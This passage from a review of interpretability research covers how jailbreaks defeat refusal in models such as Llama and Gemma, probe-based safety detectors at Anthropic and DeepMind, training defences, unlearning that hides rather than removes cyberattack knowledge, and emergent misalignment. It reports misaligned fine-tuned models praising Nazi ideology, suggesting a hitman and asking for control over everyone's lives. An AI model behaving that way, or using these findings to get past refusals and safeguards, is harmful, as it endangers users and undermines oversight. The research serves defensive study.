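A larger weakness is that the method judges refusal by the first word alone. In about 10% of Llama's successful jailbreaks and 5.5% of those on Gemma 2 2B, the reply began with the same word as the refusal. One such reply opened by declining and then answered under a new heading. Another began with "I" only because the prompt had asked for sections with Roman numerals. In these cases LOCA has almost no gap to close. Kumar and Ahuja checked complete replies for only 50 of the Llama jailbreaks, after all 20 patches, and LOCA still did better than the other methods.

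Pairing the tokens at random worked as well as pairing them in order, so the patches may carry a general signal that the original request was harmful. This weakens explanations that depend on the exact token. The results also show only that the patches are sufficient to restore refusal. The jailbreak may have worked through other changes that LOCA did not need to reverse.

### Attention heads that refuse and heads that continue

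The Haiku trace suggested that a tendency to finish a coherent sentence can override refusal. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible in two other models. They placed a compliant opening phrase either inside the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat never complied when the phrase was in the user's message, but it complied with 16% to 58% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, when the phrase began the reply.

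The researchers copied the activation of one head at a time from the successful attack into the run that ended in refusal, and measured how much the output changed. They then switched off the most influential heads during the attack. They called a head a safety head if switching it off increased compliance, and a continuation head if switching it off reduced compliance.

On the test set where Llama complied most, making three safety heads five times as strong cut compliance from 58% to 16%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Switching off those continuation heads lowered it only to 44%, while switching off three random heads left it at 58%, so the continuation heads account for at most part of the attack. The researchers judged success by matching phrases in the first 32 tokens, so they would have missed a model that began to comply and then stopped, as Haiku did.

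Safety heads had different functions in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. When asked directly, Llama identified 89% of harmful requests as harmful, but only 51.5% with its safety heads switched off, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. Switching them off in Qwen made no difference, but strengthening them fivefold lowered its figure from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because they pushed the model towards the word "No". Strengthening safety heads would therefore improve detection in Llama but force refusal in Qwen.

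### Probes as detectors in deployed systems

If a model often represents a request as harmful but still answers it, developers can read that signal directly and block the reply themselves. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It was 75% accurate in Qwen2 on harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that tracks the signal from layer to layer. On jailbreaks, it scored 98.4 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model it was tested against.

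Those are research prototypes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built probes for their production models, and they trained them on labelled examples rather than basing them on a diagnosis of particular jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which a probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

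The difficulty in training the probe is that each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and the probe should not learn to flag its opening. Anthropic's solution was to average the raw scores *z* over 16 tokens and then give each position *t* a weight in the training loss:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

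If the average score is −3 during the opening and 2 once the harmful content appears, each later position counts about 150 times as much as each opening one. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

The probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to break earlier safeguards. It did almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

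Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That figure is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because some of those requests may have been harmful. Anthropic compares it with 0.38% for its original system, but a later version without probes had already reached 0.073%. The reduction in compute is a clearer gain, since the full system used 3.5% as much as that later version.

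Paid testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack succeeded on all eight. An earlier system that used more compute had two such weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. These counts are too small to show that the new system is harder to break, but they suggest that using less compute did not make it much weaker.

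*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to separate from legitimate work because security professionals ask similar questions. The probes use only Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's input, taken from one middle layer.

Their main problem was long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 consecutive ones are harmful and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the attack. If the probe instead averages over each window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, the score is 5. DeepMind's chosen probe works roughly this way, with learned weights inside each window. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted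 to act as a classifier.

| Error | Chosen probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
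| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The chosen probe matched or beat Flash on several tests at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and rewritten stories. Sending Flash only the cases the probe was uncertain about gave a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues do not report error rates from that deployment, and they acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

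### Training refusal to survive an attack

A detector does not make the model any less willing to comply. Two methods from 2024 instead used internal activations to change how the model is trained. Lei Yu and colleagues developed the first, refusal feature adversarial training. They reasoned that if many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, developers can imitate those jailbreaks by removing that direction.

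The training method first computes the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. It then ablates that direction while the model processes some of the harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains the model on harmless requests with normal answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, the method recomputes it regularly.

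The three-number model from the first section shows why this could help. Its first two numbers both tracked harm, but only the first triggered a refusal. If training erased the first number, the model could reduce its errors only by learning to use the second. An attack that later suppressed the first number would then no longer be enough to prevent a refusal. The method also avoids the compute-intensive search for working attack prompts that adversarial training normally needs. However, the later findings show that an attack can also hide the harm itself or act through other directions, and training against the loss of one direction may not prepare the model for that.

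Circuit breakers, from Andy Zou, Long Phan and colleagues, aim at the harmful content instead of the refusal. The training needs one set of harmful requests with harmful answers and another of conversations that should stay as they are. It compares activations *h* in the original model and the model being trained:

$$L = c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + c_2 \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

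The first term applies to the harmful set and penalises the new activations for pointing in the same direction as the old ones, until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps activations on the other set close to the originals. Training begins with more weight on the first term and gradually shifts towards the second. Afterwards, when the model starts to produce harmful content, its activations should move away from the states that would let it continue. The reply may then turn into nonsense instead of a refusal.

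*HARC*, from researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, tested circuit breakers against newer methods in July 2026 and proposed its own. The new method links recognition of harm to refusal, both in the prompt and in the reply. For a harmful prompt, the added loss is

$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each *p* measures how closely an activation lines up with the harmfulness or refusal direction, and *m* is a target. With an invented target of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal gives a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. For harmless prompts, training pushes both scores down to zero or below. Other terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original.

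The table shows the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model refused. "Refusal examples" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data that HARC used. RepBend is another method that reshapes activations.

| Training | Attacks succeeding, Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks succeeding, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmless requests refused, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen |
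|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 43.0% | 63.2% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 15.7% | 25.7% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 50.9% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 1.9% | 87.8% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers worked well on Llama but did little for Qwen. RepBend stopped most attacks by refusing almost everything. HARC had the best balance. It used the same data as training on ordinary refusal examples, so comparing the two suggests that linking the two directions helped. The comparison of methods did not include refusal feature adversarial training.

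The results only partly support the diagnosis behind HARC. Its designers argued that training had to cover the reply as well as the prompt, because some attacks hide the harm until the model starts writing. But versions that covered only the prompt or only the reply stopped about as many attacks on average as the version that covered both. The main benefit of covering both was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

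The diagnosis did better at predicting where the method would struggle. In the original model, requests hidden in code produced little harmfulness signal, so training had little to link to refusal. After training, role-play and reworded attacks produced activations like those of openly harmful requests, but code attacks still produced activations like those of harmless requests. The success rate of code attacks fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34% on Qwen. The researchers suggest including such attacks when computing the directions, but have not tested this systematically. Adding a second kind of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, cut the success rate of code attacks to 6% on Llama and 19% on Qwen, but on Qwen the average across all four attacks rose from 13.3% to 26%.

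Attackers have found ways around even strong defences of this kind, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo HARC's protection.

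## Whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or hides it

The defences described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep it from reaching a user. Unlearning is further training that aims to make the model lose the knowledge itself, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds nothing to extract. Most methods use a forget set of text on the unwanted topic and a retain set of other text, on which the model should stay as it was. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. With a term to protect everything else, the quantity that training minimises is

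$$L = -E_{\text{forget}} + \lambda E_{\text{retain}}$$

Each *E* is the model's prediction error on one set, and *λ* weights the retain set's error. This loss depends only on what the model predicts. Erasing a fact lowers it, but so does any change that spoils the model's predictions whenever the topic comes up.

Researchers often measure the success of unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security measure hazardous knowledge indirectly. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), earlier tests of such knowledge were private and narrow, which limited what outside researchers could study. Li and colleagues also released RMU, an unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while preserving general ability in fields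 such as biology and computer science.

The cybersecurity part, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 questions with four answers each, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that falls to that level after unlearning may not have forgotten the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to the level of guessing in the "harm pressure" experiments but usually still represented the right answer.

### Recovering what a model had supposedly forgotten

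In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test that separates missing knowledge from knowledge that is hard to reach. An attacker fine-tuned the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, and the researchers then tested it on other facts of the same kind that nobody could infer from the first group. If unlearning had erased all the facts, training on the first group should not have restored the second. Accuracy on the second group returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning.

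Attackers may not need to change the weights. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten specific information. The results differed when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

Both studies test the model without examining its internals. They can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but not what kept it out of the answers, which a developer needs to know to design a better unlearning method.

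### Comparing each neuron with its original

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the mechanism inside unlearned models. Their unit of analysis was the neuron, the smallest working part of an MLP. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream:

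$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here *a* is the activation of neuron *j*, and *w* is its fixed output vector. The neuron therefore works like a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts.

Interpretability researchers had mostly switched from neurons to learned features, partly because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that what a neuron adds to the output is easier to interpret than what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

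Neurons are also convenient for checking a repair. Unlearning starts from the original model's weights, so every neuron in the unlearned model has a counterpart in the original, and nobody has to train a new dictionary of features. The change in one neuron's contribution is

$$\Delta_j = a'_j w'_j - a_j w_j$$

where the primes mark the unlearned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's output vector is (0, 1) and its activity on a question rises from 2 to 60. Its contribution grows from (0, 2) to (0, 60), which could easily drown out a signal of size 5 for the correct answer. That signal would still be there. An investigator can test this explanation by setting the neuron back to 2 and checking whether the answer returns.

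### What 23 unlearned models still contained

Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP-cyber. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), there were 23 unlearned models, each with about 460,000 neurons. The unlearning methods included gradient ascent; NPO and SimNPO, which train a model away from the forget text in a more controlled way; TAR, which is designed to survive later tampering; K-FADE; and CUT (a name also used for RMU).

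The researchers first changed how they scored the test. In the usual version, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%. The new version removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. A model that always picks "A" would do no better than guessing on the usual version, but it might still give the text of the right answer the highest probability. For 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

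Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms inside the models by which training had lowered the scores. One resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that training ties to a trigger and that stays dormant without it. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text, which causes a disturbance in the model's computation that disrupts the later steps. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seem to work this way. This is plausible because unlearning trains on a collection of documents, while the benchmark asks about the subject in general. A disturbance triggered by the whole topic will lower scores even on questions that the training never covered, whereas erasing the documents' facts one at a time might not.

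The other mechanism blocks the answer near the output. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers and then be suppressed near the end. Training had made a set of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as active, and with TAR the increase could reach several hundred times. Both mechanisms result from how the developers trained the model, so neither requires it to withhold anything deliberately.

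The researchers then tested whether these changes were responsible. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons, about one in ten thousand, to their original state moved some of the suppressed answers back into first place. Unlearning had also shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a consistent direction. When the researchers removed only that direction from K-FADE and CUT models, the right answer came first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

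The K-FADE and CUT results suggest that even the new marking method misses some hidden knowledge. These models ranked the right answer first less than half the time, so they were apparently among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of the material, but the intervention showed that much of it was still there. Some of the other models in that group may have lost the knowledge, or it may be hidden in a way that the researchers did not find.

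In the companion post, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose a single fact, for 15 of 18 facts. After they intervened on the neurons that helped it recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. Facts can share neurons, so the number needed to remove many facts is not simply the sum of the numbers for each. Still, erasing the knowledge behind nearly 2,000 questions would presumably change far more than a few dozen neurons, and it should not be so easy to reverse.

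Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They used cybersecurity questions and open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the proportion of methods that hide knowledge could differ for other subjects or larger models.

Comparing neurons also worked well in a test where the researchers knew the right answers. Of 68 small sets of added weights, each of which fine-tunes a model, 58 produced a hidden behaviour such as belief in an implanted false fact. Claude Opus 5.5 audited those 58 three times each without knowing what they had been trained to do. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it also had neuron readings. Opus 5.5 graded the answers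 too, but it had the training descriptions to check them against.

### What a retest of unlearning needs

A developer might use unlearning to stop a model from giving dangerous cybersecurity help. For most of these 23 models, the developer would have been wrong to consider the problem solved when the WMDP score fell to 25%. That score means the model no longer selects the right letter under the conditions of the test. To find out whether the knowledge behind the dangerous help is gone, the developer also has to compare the model's internals with the original's, reverse the largest changes and check whether the knowledge returns. Fine-tuning on part of the forgotten material, as Deeb and Roger did, is a useful further check. A model that passes all these checks could still contain the knowledge in a form they don't reach, but the developer would have much better grounds for thinking it was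 gone.

Hiding knowledge can still be worthwhile if the developer keeps control of the weights. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) presents a method designed to suppress knowledge while leaving the original weights unchanged. It selects the neurons whose activity varies most across the forget set, then trains small additional networks to turn those neurons down on forget-set inputs and leave them alone otherwise. Users could not remove these networks from a model running on a company's own servers, though they could still look for prompts that get past them. If the model were available to download, anyone could remove the networks.

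### Filtering the knowledge out before training

Developers could avoid the problem by never training the model on the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology. It starts from a 2023 observation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which further fine-tuning can remove. The two mechanisms in the neuron study look like examples of such a wrapper.

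O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a simple search flagged the pretraining documents that contained at least two of them, about 8.4% of the total. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 documents, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

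The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One used unfiltered data. The "strong filter" removed every flagged document throughout training. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase, but in the shorter final phase it used the classifier, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered models did poorly on the hazardous biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

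They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, including circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations on harmful content. The researchers chose not to test TAR, partly because earlier work had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Neurons that fire hundreds of times too strongly could well cause these problems, though neither study tested the connection.

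Filtering probably holds up better because the attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of undoing a small change. But the 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the text used to train each model, so an attacker with more data and computing power might still succeed.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or it finds with a search tool. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, so they complement filtering. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Their models were small, and even the unfiltered one reached only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A larger model might work out more of the missing material from what the filter leaves in.

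Filtering also cannot repair an existing model, because the developer would have to train a new one. Filtered models could still help in judging attempts to unlearn, because they show how a model scores when it has never seen the material. The wording of multiple-choice questions sometimes reveals the answer, so a model can rank the right answer first without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues made a version of the biology test that reduces such shortcuts. If a filtered model did nearly as well as an unlearned one on the same questions, the unlearned model's score would be weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The neuron study tested cybersecurity, so these biology models cannot settle the question for its 14 models, but the same comparison could be made using models filtered for cybersecurity material.

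Filtering also risks removing useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter from a company that works with Anthropic on this problem, points out that a model can hardly learn biology without learning some virology. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, instead trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a particular subset of the weights, which the developer can then delete. This would make removal a planned step in training, provided the remaining weights have not learned the same material.

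## The features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model far more than its developers intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an example they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, without any warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a set of harmless questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way, about 50% of its answers were misaligned.

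Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak because the model usually still refused openly harmful requests. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching, the same answers did not have this effect on the usual test questions. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the model had picked up on the intent behind the answers, since an assistant that gives users unsafe code without telling them looks malicious. This hypothesis did not identify what had changed inside the model.

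Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced the failure, so it was not specific to code. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. They then produced the same failure in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers took this as a sign that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

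### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

To find it, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that existed before any chat training, because they expected the relevant features to form there. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, both before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and calculated how much the average activity of each feature had changed:

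$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The researchers ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. To find out which of these could cause misalignment, they steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength. They then tried the 40 most effective features at 15 strengths, and for each feature used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This produced a final list of ten features. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models also reduced misalignment.

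They only then worked out what the ten features represented, by reading the text that activated each one most. The strongest feature, which had ranked tenth by increase, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity distinguished these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96 out of 1. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

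### What the toxic persona feature controls

The increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the bad-advice and insecure-code models and their well-trained counterparts. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and when offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, calls steering a "blunt instrument" because the steered answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off.

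Steering shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but doesn't explain why training on bad car advice would strengthen it. To find out, Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the feature and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training dataset. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and worsened on almost every good-advice one. Training can therefore fit bad advice quickly by strengthening the toxic persona, which also strengthens the persona's other behaviour. This test connects what was found inside the model to the training that caused the failure, which the Haiku jailbreak trace could not do.

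The toxic persona explains only part of emergent misalignment. Steering with it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways depending on their data, and none matched the effect of any single feature. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found similar variety across 8 open models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, so a feature chosen for its effect on the overall rate may leave some of the bad behaviour unexplained.

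### Estimating which features caused an answer

Nine features increased more than the toxic persona feature, but none was among the ten that best controlled misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can strengthen features for medical vocabulary or a style of answering as well as those that cause harm. The researchers tested only the 1,000 features that increased most, so they could have missed one with a small increase but a large effect. The comparison also requires two closely related models, one with the failure and one without.

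*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) presents a method that needs only the misaligned model. ("Latent" is OpenAI's word for a feature.) The method starts with a prompt that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. For a bad answer, it estimates how much less likely that answer would have been if a given feature had been at its average level.

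With about 2 million features, there are too many to test one by one. The researchers therefore use the same kind of first-order estimate as LOCA, the method for explaining individual jailbreaks, and multiply the size of the change by the slope at the current activation:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here *x* is the activation at token *t* of the prompt, *x̄* is the average activation over many prompts, and *d* is the direction of feature *i*. The slope *g* is the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a higher loss means a less likely answer. If *δ* is positive, the feature made the answer more likely.

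The researchers repeat the calculation for a good answer to the same prompt and subtract. They then average the difference over tokens and over many pairs of answers. The table shows invented numbers for two features at one token.

| | Provocative tone | Medical vocabulary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activity above average | 3 | 10 |
| Slope for the bad answer | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Attribution for the bad answer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
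| Slope for the good answer | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Attribution for the good answer | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0 |

Returning "provocative tone" to its average would raise the loss on the bad answer by about 0.6, making it roughly 45% less likely. It would also make the good answer more likely. "Medical vocabulary" would rank first by activity because it is much more active, but it helps both answers equally, so its difference is zero.

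The estimate assumes a roughly constant slope between the feature's current level and its average, so it can be badly wrong when the effect levels off within that range. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore used attribution only to choose 100 candidates, which they then tested by steering.

Their first case was a model trained to give inaccurate health information, from which they collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. Their second, for which they used 148 pairs, was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, a problem similar to the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. In both cases, they compared 100 features chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect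 was larger.

One feature increased both misalignment (by 53%) and undesirable validation (by 40%) more than any other feature the researchers tested. They called it the "provocative" feature because it responds to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory answers. The shared feature suggests that giving malicious advice and agreeing too readily with a user overlap inside the model, even though they look like separate problems that need separate repairs. The researchers did not test whether retraining against one would also reduce the other.

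### Assistant features that weaken

Wang and colleagues had studied mainly the features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Strengthening some of these made the misaligned models behave well again. Many of the most effective were active on explanations, advice or the answers in question-and-answer text, which is what a helpful assistant mostly writes.

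The feature that had weakened most was also the best at restoring alignment. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% across the misaligned models, whereas every other feature that restored alignment made the answers less coherent. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature, and it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A similar feature may partly explain why *Any-Depth Alignment*, described earlier, brings back refusal by inserting that kind of marker into a harmful answer.

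Weakening these helpful features in the original GPT-4o usually did little to misalign it. By contrast, strengthening the toxic persona and similar features misaligned the original model, and weakening them made the damaged models less misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. An investigator who looked only for features that could misalign a healthy model would probably have missed the assistant persona, even though strengthening it was the most effective way to realign the damaged models.

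### Replication in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outside researchers had to look for the same mechanism in other models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) reports similar features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Ablating ten of them at a single layer reduced misalignment considerably, but not to zero. In Llama, the features also became surprisingly active after training on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. An increase in such a feature's activation is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to a model trained on good data.

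In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four open models on good and bad advice about the same subject and compared the results, so that changes caused by the subject itself would cancel out. From the features that changed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to alignment, and 25 of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. Random features from the same group almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

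The results also support two of OpenAI's later findings. The size of a feature's change did not predict how well it steered the model, which is the weakness that attribution is meant to address. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in Llama also cut misalignment after bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently reduce it.

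*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that ablating a misalignment direction taken from one model can have the opposite effect on a model trained on different data. A developer would therefore need to retest the diagnosis for each new fine-tuning run before using it to choose a repair.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories and posts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on this human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the documents did produce misalignment, at rates of up to 10.8%. One explanation is that models learn about villains from ordinary text and fine-tuning connects such a character to the assistant's role. The format of the examples or the style of machine-written text could also explain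 part of the difference.

### Repair with a few good examples

If bad fine-tuning mostly strengthens a character already present in the model, a little good fine-tuning might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 to 140 examples (30 to 35 steps of four), its misalignment score was 0.1% or lower, and the 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, the score was 0.5%.

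The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature had weakened but not returned to its original level. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have mainly suppressed the broad misbehaviour and left more of the original fault in place than training on secure code did.

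Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether such quick repairs are real. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to repair it. The repaired model resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. They write in the abstract that rapid realignment largely disappears under these conditions, but they describe realignment in the caption to their plot of the matched runs, so it is unclear how much of the effect remained.

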